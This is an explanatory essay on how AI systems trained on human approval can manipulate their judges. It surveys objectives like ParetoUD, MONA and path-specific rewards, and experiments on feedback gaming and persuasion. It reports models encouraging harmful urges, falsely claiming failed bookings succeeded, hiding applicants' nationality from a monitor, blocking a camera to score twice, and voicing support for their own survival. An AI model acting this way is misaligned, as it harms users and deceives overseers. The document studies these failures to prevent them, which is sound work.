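ParetoUD permits action when the selves agree. Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The AI can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. A Taylor who became a cook would prefer cooking, and one who became a teacher would prefer teaching, but every possible Taylor thinks being stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore lets the AI encourage either career and rules out doing nothing.

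Kanwal and Tran object that the objective would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. They overstate this slightly by treating inaction as always acceptable under ParetoUD, which Taylor's case contradicts. Their practical worry is still strong, because an action fails the test if the person would rate it below inaction in any cognitive state the AI could produce, including states the person will never enter. For example, if an assistant could, through some strange conversation, turn a user into someone who resents all reminders, that possible person would rate a reminder to take medicine below silence. The reminder would therefore fail the test, even if the assistant never had that conversation.

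The veto would stop an assistant from persuading the violinist to leave the orchestra, since the violinist objects at the start. It would also stop an assistant from persuading the frightened flyer, who objects just as firmly. A flyer who asked for therapy might get it, if no possible later self disagreed. Because ParetoUD rules out changes that people refuse, it can't help anyone whose refusal is part of the problem. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no useful action passes the test in a setting, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

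### Whether toy examples are enough

The examples are simpler than real life, with a person who has only two states of mind and round-number ratings. This doesn't matter for refuting the claim that an objective never causes undesirable influence. One counterexample is enough, and the examples supply one for every objective that isn't extremely cautious. The examples also assume that the AI knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how actions change them, so the difficulties they show can't come from ignorance of what people want. A real developer would have to learn this information from feedback, perhaps by grouping people in similar states of mind.

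The examples don't show how often an objective fails. The real-time objective handles Derek well and the initial one protects Bob, so a developer with a narrow product might find an objective that suits it, using the comparison to see what could go wrong. Carroll and colleagues' pessimism is more justified for general assistants, which have to deal with people like Bob, Derek and Diana all at once.

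The real-time objective favors inaction only if natural Bob rates the conspiracy theories low enough, and how low depends on the horizon. Even if −100 is unrealistically high for someone who dreads becoming a believer, a much lower rating may not be enough. With one step a day for a year, he would have to rate the first conspiracy theory below −32,750. Influenced Bob could then raise his own ratings, and natural Bob would have to lower his again. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and note that it has no natural end.

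The examples also don't show that training finds the best policies. In an early workshop version, Carroll and colleagues wrote that agents trained with current techniques "will systematically attempt" to shift people's preferences. In the published version, they say that current techniques may implicitly reward such influence. The mathematics supports this weaker claim, but only experiments can settle the stronger one. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on one such experiment, Carroll (2024) describes manipulation emerging when researchers trained a chatbot to get thumbs-up from users.

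### What counts as doing nothing

The inaction policy is easy to define for Bob because the AI has a button for it, but a news site always has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues take real news as the default because a site that ranked stories by votes would show it anyway. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default instead, a site that showed real news and kept its users' trust would count as influencing them. The constrained objective would then require the site to disillusion its users, because clickbait would have done so by default.

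Social media researchers have tried several baselines, including a chronological feed, random recommendations and no platform at all. There are at least as many possible baselines for an assistant, whose inaction could mean refusing to answer, giving a stock reply or not existing. If the baseline is a world without the assistant, even plain advice about managing a job and an orchestra counts as influence once the user believes it, because a cognitive state includes beliefs. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief or a full stomach should usually not count as a change in someone's reward function. But they doubt that developers can separate beliefs and hunger from preferences in practice, because current methods of learning rewards capture all of them together.

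Three of the eight objectives (natural-shifts, constrained and ParetoUD) need a definition of inaction to use as a baseline, including the two that were safest in the examples. The other five don't. The real-time and final-reward policies, for example, make Bob a believer whichever baseline is chosen, and the baseline only affects whether that counts as "influence". Carroll and colleagues argue that developers should be more cautious where inaction is hard to define. That is reasonable advice, but it doesn't provide a way to compute the three objectives that need a baseline.

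### Preferences about one's own preferences

In a DR-MDP, a person can rate what the AI does and what happens in the world, but can't directly rate a change in their own cognitive state. Two violinists might both rate persuasion at −100, one because she dislikes nagging, though she wouldn't mind losing interest in the orchestra, and the other because she dreads no longer caring about music, though she could put up with any amount of nagging. They have the same reward function in the model, even though the first might welcome a gentler kind of persuasion that the second would find worse.

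Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions rate changes from one cognitive state to another, for instance by replacing R_θ(s, a, s′) with

R_θ(s, θ₁, a, s′, θ₂)

where the action takes the person from θ₁ to θ₂. A flyer could then dislike every session of therapy and still give a high rating to losing the fear. This would record consent and refusal more accurately, and it would separate the two violinists. But the former violinist would have views about the change too, and would probably approve of it. The developer would again have to decide which self's ratings to use.

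Kanwal and Tran use the word "meta-preferences" for something different. Theirs are limits on the policies an AI may use while it tries to improve a person's wellbeing. One limit concerns conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, which range from passing wants through practical goals to identity and lasting values. If D(θ_t) measures how much these layers disagree at step t, the AI must keep

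Σ γ^t D(θ_t) ≤ ε

where γ is at most 1 and can give later conflict less weight, and ε is the amount of conflict the developer will tolerate. Their example is someone who works to support a family but takes on so much work that the family suffers. The AI should help bring the goal back into line with the commitment behind it.

This limit wouldn't protect the amateur violinist, whose layers conflict because the job and the orchestra compete for the same evenings. The assistant could remove the conflict by persuading the violinist to stop caring about the orchestra. The violinist would then approve of the change, which would also satisfy Kanwal and Tran's requirement of later endorsement. Only their separate limit on how far and how fast preferences may move could prevent this, and it would also apply to the flyer's therapy.

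## Removing the incentive to influence the judge

To limit how far an assistant may change people, someone has to decide how much change is too much. Developers could avoid that decision if the assistant gained nothing by changing the person who judges it. Training would then no longer favour talking the violinist out of the orchestra.

Most designs that remove an AI's reward for influencing people do nothing to stop it from influencing them as a side effect, so what people endorse can still change.

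### Drawing the incentive

A causal influence diagram shows where an incentive could come from. Squares stand for an agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. An arrow from one shape to another means the first can affect the second.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) includes a diagram of a site that chooses posts to get clicks. Arrows run from a square for the posts to a circle for the user's opinion and a diamond for clicks, and from the opinion to the clicks. The posts can therefore get clicks directly, because the user likes them, or indirectly, by changing the user's opinion.

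The site has an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinion if changing that opinion is a means of getting more clicks. A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the opinion, to the reward. Everitt and Hutter point out that a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

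In the diagram for later endorsement, the square is the assistant's advice, the circle is the user's standards, and the diamond is the user's verdict. The advice affects the verdict both by changing those standards and by changing how the user's year goes. Developers want to reward the assistant for its effect on the user's year but not for its effect on the user's standards.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) observes that the unwanted route has two arrows, one from the posts to the user's opinions and one from those opinions to the reward, and that removing either would remove the incentive. A site can hardly stop its posts from affecting opinions, but its developer can keep the changed opinions from affecting the reward by basing it on the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts.

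This depends on where the model that predicts clicks comes from. According to *Discovering Agents* (2022), if developers fitted it to past users' clicks, a change in how people react to content would also change its predictions. Those users' opinions were shifting as they read, so its predictions can include clicks caused by the shift. A predictor trained on past verdicts can reward flattery for the same reason.

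### Learning that an agent can rig

Some agents learn their goals while they act. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), a child choosing between banking and medicine asks one parent and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal, so it gives a reward of 10, while medicine gives 1.

Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". By choosing whom to ask, the child chooses the goal, so the learning process is riggable. To define this exactly, let h be everything that happens, and let P(R | h) be the probability that the agent ends up with reward function R. An agent following policy π can expect to end up with this mixture of reward functions:

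Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R

The process is unriggable if, whatever has happened so far, the expected mixture is the same for every policy.

A stricter condition is that facts outside the agent's control settle what it learns. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule P(R | μ) links each possible environment μ to reward functions, and the agent learns about its reward only by learning which environment it is in:

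P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

If the parents always agree, but the child doesn't know what they agree on, then asking either one only uncovers a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, both goals are equally likely whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the goal depends on which one the child asked.

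A chess example shows why this difference matters. A coin toss decides which colour an agent will play, and the agent earns a reward if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to receive the other colour's reward instead. The chance of each reward stays at one half, so the process is unriggable. Yet the agent does best by switching, because it then earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

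Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. A weaker converse also holds. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a large enough set of possible environments, with the same expected reward functions and therefore the same best policies. But the matching process may have to learn odd goals, such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, so the theorem doesn't show that the switch in the chess example is harmless.

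Riggable learning has a worse fault. Suppose that asking the mother costs one point, whichever career turns out to be the goal.

| Whom the child asks | Value by the banker's standard | Value by the doctor's standard | Goal the child adopts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banking | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Medicine | 1 |

Asking the father is better by both standards, but the child asks the mother, giving up a certain point to get the easier goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if its best policy makes this kind of sacrifice under some relabelling, which replaces the original reward functions with others and leaves the rest of the process unchanged.

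An assistant that learned its goal from a user's later verdict could face the same choice. A month of nagging might leave the violinist worse off by both their old and new standards, but if it also made them much easier to please, the assistant could still score higher than if it had not nagged them.

A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, points out a large gap in these definitions. Suppose an agent's reward is the number of times its teacher smiles. The agent has nothing to learn about this reward, so the process is unriggable, but the agent can still raise its score by drugging the teacher. A reward of 1 whenever a user says yes after a year is just as fixed, so an assistant trained on it passes both tests and still gains by persuading the violinist. The tests are useful only when the agent treats the verdict as evidence of what the user wants,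 rather than as the thing to maximise.

### Asking what the judge would have said

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent has to maximise whatever reward someone will have written in an envelope an hour from now. It can write the note itself. If the instruction refers to what the note would have said had nobody switched the agent on, then writing a note no longer helps. In general, the developer picks a default policy π₀ and defines the goal in each environment by what the agent would have learned under that policy:

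P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h)

The agent's real actions don't appear on the right-hand side. The counterfactual oracle applies the same idea to answering questions.

To test this, the researchers put the two parents in a small grid with a robot, some money and a stethoscope. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The ordinary robot adopts whichever parent's answer it hears first. The counterfactual robot's default policy is to walk to the mother, so its goal is whatever she would say. In the table, the mother's answer counts as correct.

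| Parents' answers | Ordinary robot | Its true reward | Counterfactual robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Known: both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown and independent | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the ordinary robot wastes four steps to hear an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoids a question whose answer would be inconvenient. Until it asks, its goal weights the two careers equally, and by that standard taking the money is worth 4.9. A company would do something similar if it chose not to survey users who were likely to complain.

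Everitt and Hutter compare the counterfactual approach with two others in their toy world with an expert and a fool, where the agent learns from whichever one it meets. In the first alternative, the agent scores its plans by its current goal. If it also expects feedback to change its later actions, it runs away from both of them, because either could divert it from that goal. If it instead plans as though its current goal will govern all its future actions, it accepts feedback without seeking or avoiding it. But it then meets the expert only by luck, and it might accidentally take away the user's ability to correct it.

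In the second alternative, the agent treats feedback as evidence about the user's true preferences, which it can't change. It gains nothing from the fool's approval if it knows the fool approves of everything. But the developer has to specify how much each source's feedback reveals, including feedback from people the agent has manipulated. The agent can't learn this from data, because nobody observes the true preferences. If the developer trusts the expert and the fool equally, the agent may average their answers.

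The counterfactual agent instead works out what feedback it would have received under a safe policy, such as staying in the part of the grid where it can meet only the expert. It still has a reason to seek information about that feedback. This is usually desirable, although Everitt and Hutter warn that an agent could even force users to answer questions.

In the violinist's case, the safe policy might be to give only plain advice. The assistant would then serve the standards the violinist would have after receiving only that advice and still wanting to play, so it would gain nothing by changing the violinist's actual standards. It could still change people as a side effect, as it changed Derek under the similar natural-shifts objective.

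### Valuing an action as if nobody had changed

Another approach calculates the reward itself as if the person had not changed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use it for what they call delicate parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Political opinions are an example. Let Z(a) be how the delicate part develops after action a, and let ā be some default action. An ordinary agent maximises

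expected U(a, Z(a))

while an agent with a path-specific objective maximises

expected U(a, Z(ā))

So the action has its real effects on everything else, but the calculation uses the opinions that people would have had under the default.

Suppose the default in the orchestra example is plain advice. Most users who receive it still care about the orchestra a year later. If only 10% of people with those standards would endorse having been talked out of playing, persuasion is worth 0.1 instead of 0.9, and plain advice is still worth 0.7.

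The objective can still favour suggestions that have the side effect of changing what people care about. Suppose the assistant can suggest either practising alone at home or attending fewer rehearsals. People whose standards had followed the default would endorse the first suggestion 72% of the time and the second 70%. But those who practise alone gradually stop caring about the orchestra. The objective favours practising alone because its endorsement rate is two percentage points higher, and it takes no account of the lost interest.

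Farquhar and colleagues illustrate both parts of this with an agent fetching ice cream. The long route earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream melts on the way. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short route. An agent that calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path takes the long route. When the researchers made this second agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes knocked the person in by accident and then took the short route.

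They also tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, treating users' interests as delicate but their loyalty to the site as fair to influence. The training procedure compared recommenders by the clicks they would have received if interests had followed a baseline. The researchers tried three baselines. One kept interests fixed, another simulated random recommendations, and the third made each user's favourite topic slightly more appealing at every step.

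All three slowed the change in users' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But interests still changed, as they did even when the site recommended articles at random, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. An accurate recommender changed interests faster than a random one because it kept showing people the same topic. This is clear evidence that a system can change people without being rewarded for it, though the researchers designed the simulated users to come to like what they were shown.

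The method is therefore safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people hear arguments from many directions. That reason applies less to someone who gets most of their advice from one assistant. Stability also fails if the articles that most interest a person would also radicalise them, because the site would then choose the same articles as one designed to radicalise its readers.

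The method is hard to apply outside a simulation. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure a path-specific effect without further assumptions. For example, nobody can observe a violinist who has been through a year of persuasion but whose standards are what they would have been without it. The developer also has to decide which parts of a person are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

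### Penalising the change itself

The natural-shifts objective grew out of a study that does take side effects into account. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) set out to predict, before deployment, how a recommender would change its users, and to train it to change them less.

In their simulation, a user's taste is a direction on a circle, and items closer to that direction appeal more. Users start near 130 degrees. The researchers made users choose less randomly around 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. They trained a neural network on 7,500 records of ten choices each to learn how tastes change. The records contained only what the system had offered and what users had picked, but the researchers also gave the network the relationship between tastes and choices.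 Its predictions of how tastes would develop under random recommendations, which it had not trained on, resembled what actually happened.

The penalised recommender maximises the sum of three scores for the items people choose. The first score is based on their current tastes, the second on their initial tastes, and the third on the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The table gives average totals for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

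| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans far ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans far ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, planning ahead produced the highest engagement, but what users chose had no value by their original tastes. The one-step planner also changed users, though less. The penalty prevented most of the change and cut engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as a slight drop.

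A real developer would have to train and test with the learned model of users. Training on it produced a three-score total of 15.52, nearly as high as the 16.05 from training on the simulated users themselves. The model was less reliable for testing, where it put the unpenalised recommender's total at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimates still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but a developer who had only those estimates would have underestimated the harm. Because the researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation, the results can't show how often manipulation is rewarded in practice.

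The penalty has a drawback that path-specific objectives avoid. It scores the items people actually choose, and those choices depend on their real tastes, so the recommender can gain by keeping those tastes close to the baseline. This risks reward lock-in. For example, if a violinist were losing interest in the orchestra for their own reasons, an assistant with a penalty like this might try to revive that interest.

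### Approving each step before its outcome

Weeks of persuasion pay off only because training credits the early conversations with the verdict that comes later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the method comes from Google DeepMind. Instead of the total of present and future rewards, MONA maximises only

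r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer looks ahead on the agent's behalf, and gives this approval without seeing what the action led to.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets an undeserved reward through two or more steps that work only in combination. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has a control incentive over the current state and the current rewards, but not over any later ones. It therefore gains nothing now by making a future judge more lenient. It can still gain by fooling the overseer about the present step, so MONA does nothing to prevent a single flattering reply.

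The experiments compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods in each. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but wrote better code. Of the three settings, this one is the closest to shaping a judge, because the tests the model writes help determine how strictly its code is marked.

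In the second setting, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide the information in the tone of the summary. When a Welsh and an English applicant had identical finances, it described the Welsh applicant's favourably and the English applicant's with concern. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationality on the form did not affect its performance.

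The third setting was a grid in which an agent pushed a box into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera saw the box go in. An agent that planned far ahead blocked the camera with one box and scored twice. The MONA agent scored once, as intended. Among agents with intermediate planning horizons, those with longer horizons were more likely to cheat. But when the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, agents with some horizons performed well without cheating.

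MONA gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognise, along with bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that training with MONA could have produced AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts at the time. They advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct. They intend it for systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

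### Foresight and hindsight

Hindsight simulation and MONA give developers opposite instructions. Hindsight simulation shows the judge an outcome, whereas MONA requires the overseer not to see one.

An overseer who approves whatever leads to a good outcome can reward a trick without noticing it, as Farquhar and colleagues found in the loan setting. They based the approval for each summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The copy wasn't learning, so it and the model couldn't develop a code together during training. But the model learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to the profitable decision, and nationality affected the loans again.

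A verdict given after a year is an extreme case of approval based on outcomes. If a developer uses it to reward the conversations that preceded it, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Replacing the verdict with a forecast doesn't solve the problem. Farquhar and colleagues describe an overseer who consults a prediction market about the loan summaries. Traders might spot the hidden nationality and predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the trick. Approval based on a forecast of the violinist's endorsement would likewise reward persuasion, one step at a time. The overseer has to judge whether the advice is good for the user rather than predict whether the user will later endorse it.

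Farquhar and colleagues think foresight will be safer for very capable systems, with other methods used to catch deception within a single step. Their argument is strong for long relationships, in which an assistant has many chances to change the user. It is weaker for a single purchase, where the buyer's requirement stays the same and a false claim is the main danger. An overseer could also improve their foresight by studying records of musicians who took demanding jobs without an assistant's help, because the assistant couldn't have influenced those records.

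An assistant trained with MONA can still change its users. In a busy week, it might suggest that the violinist skip one rehearsal, and an overseer could reasonably approve. If most weeks are busy, the violinist may have left the orchestra by the end of the year, even though no reward depended on their leaving. The overseer would have to consider the suggestions together, instead of one at a time, to notice this.

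## What trained systems do to the people who rate them

Even when a reward favours influencing people, training may not produce a system that can do it. The simulated recommenders described earlier learned to influence their users, but researchers had designed those users to be changeable. For language models, the evidence comes from training on simulated users, experiments that measure how much chatbots change real people's opinions, and companies' records of how people rate chatbots in everyday use.

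A model can raise its ratings by exploiting how people rate, without changing the people. It can also change what they believe or want. Most of the evidence is about immediate ratings and beliefs, and very little is about preferences.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, then repeated this with the updated model until ratings stopped rising.

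They chose four settings where they expected trouble.

| Setting | What the simulated user does | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Describes a harmful urge and rewards encouragement | Encourage the urge |
| Booking help | Asks for a booking that always fails, and can't see the error | Claim success, ignore the error or cast doubt on the trip |
| Action advice | Asks whether to try something harmful, and tends to give higher ratings after trying it | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
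| Political questions | Reveals an opinion and rewards agreement | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere, apart from some of the action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit considers selling medicine from the pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model calls the plan clever and adds, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings."

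In the therapy and political settings, the model learned to get high immediate ratings by approving of urges or opinions the users already had. In the booking setting, it made users falsely believe that their booking had succeeded. Collecting ratings later would usually correct for this, since a traveller without a ticket finds out at the airport. It would help less with the model's other tactic, talking people out of the trip, because someone who stays at home may never learn that the booking had failed.

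### Advice that changes what the user does

The action-advice setting comes closest to rewarding a later verdict. In one example, a user under stress at work asks whether online bingo is a safe way to relax. After the model replies, another language model estimates the probability that the user will play, and the program uses that probability to decide at random whether they do. The conversation then continues, and the user, who has or hasn't played, rates the model's next reply. Users who played have had a good time, so they tend to give higher ratings.

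The model's first reply therefore affects its second rating by influencing what the user does in between. During training, the model learned to raise that rating by omitting the drawbacks, and a much larger share of users then did the harmful thing. An assistant that talked the violinist out of the orchestra would earn its reward in the same way.

The researchers wrote the good experience into the simulation, and they call this unrealistic. They argue that a model could still learn to recognise the users who would enjoy themselves in the short term and encourage only those. The results in this setting show that training can teach a model to change a user's actions when its reward depends on doing so. They don't show that a model can change a person's preferences, because the simulated user's reaction to bingo was fixed in advance. Williams and colleagues call their results "feedback gaming"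 and think "tampering" better suits deeper and more lasting changes, such as those to preferences or values.

The conversations were also short, with at most two replies from the model in the main experiments. The researchers tried up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. So the theory that longer horizons make more influence worthwhile is still largely untested in language models.

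### Two users in a hundred

Few real people would thank a therapist for encouraging a drug habit. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with users who mostly gave good ratings only to sound advice, plus a minority who also rewarded harmful encouragement. A short profile of each user described those in the minority as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent.

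Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to behave properly with the others. In another version, the profiles didn't use the word "gullible" and differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to treat people who liked red differently from people who liked blue. In a third version, users began with identical profiles and messages, so the model had to tell them apart as they talked. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with the rest.

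This matters for any reward that depends on the user's verdict. A model usually knows nothing about a paid annotator, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. An assistant that has talked to a user for a year knows a lot about the person who will judge it. Even if persuasion would backfire with most users, training could still favour using it on the few whose opinions are easy to change, and the problem would not show up in average approval.

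### Safety data and filters

The researchers tried two remedies, the first of which was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training, up to 75% of the data. This reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, but it improved the model's scores on public tests of flattery and toxic language. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem, since models trained on ratings often scored no worse than the original. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ.

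They then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. Filtering often helped, but none of the four versions they tested was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about the ticket, but the model learned to discourage the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline conversations that were left.

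Williams and colleagues let a trained model write private notes before replying. In these notes, the model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The researchers warn that the notes may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so reading them didn't settle what the model was trying to do.

The experiment used no real users, partly because testing such models on people would be unethical. The researchers cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which ordinary RLHF led models to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right. That study supports the claim that models can game real human feedback, but it covered only immediate ratings and much less serious cases.

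### A test on a newer model

Llama-3-8B is a small model from 2024. Williams and colleagues found similar effects in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but those models are old too, and neither result shows how a current assistant behaves.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, ran a different kind of test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic. They wrote 360 prompts that invited bad answers, such as a user asking the model to confirm a dubious belief or make a moral judgment for them. Claude wrote 32 answers to each prompt. A reward model trained to score helpful, honest and harmless responses highly then selected the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large groups of these answers. If the reward model gave higher scores to answers that took over the user's judgment, such answers should have become more common among those selected as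 the groups grew.

Their share hardly changed, so a reward model of this kind gave the behaviour little encouragement but didn't discourage it either. This is more reassuring than the results from simulated thumbs-up, because developers usually combine several sources of reward instead of relying on raw user ratings. The comparison is loose, though, because the researchers only selected among answers and did not train a model on them, and the classifier sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference.

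### When a model's answers skew the comparisons

A model can also affect its own training without influencing the people who rate it. In RLHF, annotators record which of the model's own answers is better, but not why. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows what can happen if a model's best answers also share an unwanted feature.

They built such a model from Qwen2.5-7B. When a prompt contained "can you", the model gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't, about equally often. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst.

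In 41.21% of the pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, while in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. When two answers were otherwise similar, the judge chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it did not favor the word itself. People who labelled the same kind of data produced a similar imbalance, 36.05% against 1.31%.

Given two answers with similar content, a reward model trained on these pairs scored the one that mentioned AI higher in 76.9% of cases. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19.4% to nearly 100%. Simply picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised it from 20% to 60%. This selection method also amplified nine more harmful features, including sexist claims, promotion of Tesla and Nike, and statements in favour of the model's own survival.

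Hahm and colleagues varied the set-up to find the cause:

| Change to the experiment | Share of answers with the unwanted feature |
|---|---|
| Answers that mention AI are only slightly better | Rises from 11.0% to 33.2% |
| Answers that mention AI are no better | Doesn't rise |
| The link to quality holds for all prompts, with no trigger words | Rises from 45.4% to 97.2% |
| An ordinary model, Qwen3-4B, trains on the skewed comparisons | Rises from 10.0% to 21.4% |

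The first three rows come from picking the best of up to 16 answers, and the last from reinforcement learning. The feature also became more common when the researchers used outside reward models that had no preference for it, because those models still picked the better answers. Replacing the reward model therefore isn't enough if the model being trained still links the feature with quality.

Existing remedies that reduced the feature also improved the answers less. With one specialised reward model, the trained model beat its original version more than 90% of the time, but every answer mentioned AI. Two others limited the feature to at most 59% and 67% of answers, but their win rates were only 64% and 70%. Collecting new comparisons and retraining suppressed the feature by the fifth round, but quality also improved more slowly.

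The raters' beliefs and preferences stayed the same in these experiments, so the flaw is in what ratings record, and collecting the ratings a year later wouldn't fix it. Suppose an assistant gave its best advice about managing a busy week in the same replies that belittled the orchestra. A musician who later praised the advice would also be rewarding the belittling. However, the researchers deliberately linked quality to bias, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such a link.

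### How long a changed opinion lasts

Experiments on political persuasion measure changes in real people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that collected about 77,000 responses from adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talked to a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and rated the statements again. The conversations averaged nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

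One version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.62 points on average. In the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained when researchers contacted people again a month later. If the same share of an 8.62-point shift lasted, a single short conversation would still account for between three and four points after a month.

Hackenburg and colleagues also used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict how much each possible reply would change a participant's opinion. At every turn, a chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one the model predicted would change the participant's opinion most. This added 2.32 points to the effect of open models. One with only 8 billion parameters went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as that version of GPT-4o. Commercial models that had already had extensive training gained less, about 0.6 points.

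This system was rewarded directly for changing people's opinions. A system trained on approval would first have to learn that changing people's opinions raises their approval. The experiment shows that once persuasion is rewarded, data from real conversations are enough to make even a small model more persuasive.

In the political experiments, tailoring replies to the individual added less than a point on average, whereas Williams and colleagues found sharp targeting. The results are compatible because Williams and colleagues built users who differed greatly in what they would reward, while the chatbots in the political experiments were given personal details that may have been little help in persuading someone. Those experiments also lasted minutes, so they can't show what an assistant might learn about a person in a year.

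The most effective instruction was to offer plenty of facts and evidence, and methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This suggests much of the change was in people's beliefs. But agreement with a political statement also depends on values, and the study didn't measure beliefs and values separately. Waiting may not correct the false beliefs, because someone who hears a false claim about public policy may never learn the truth.

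Scientific American reported a separate experiment in which chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump with more than 2,000 US adults. The chatbots shifted participants' candidate preferences by a couple of points on a 100-point scale, and many participants still felt persuaded a month later. A shift in candidate preference is closer to a change in what someone wants, but it too can come from new beliefs about the candidates.

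### The ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

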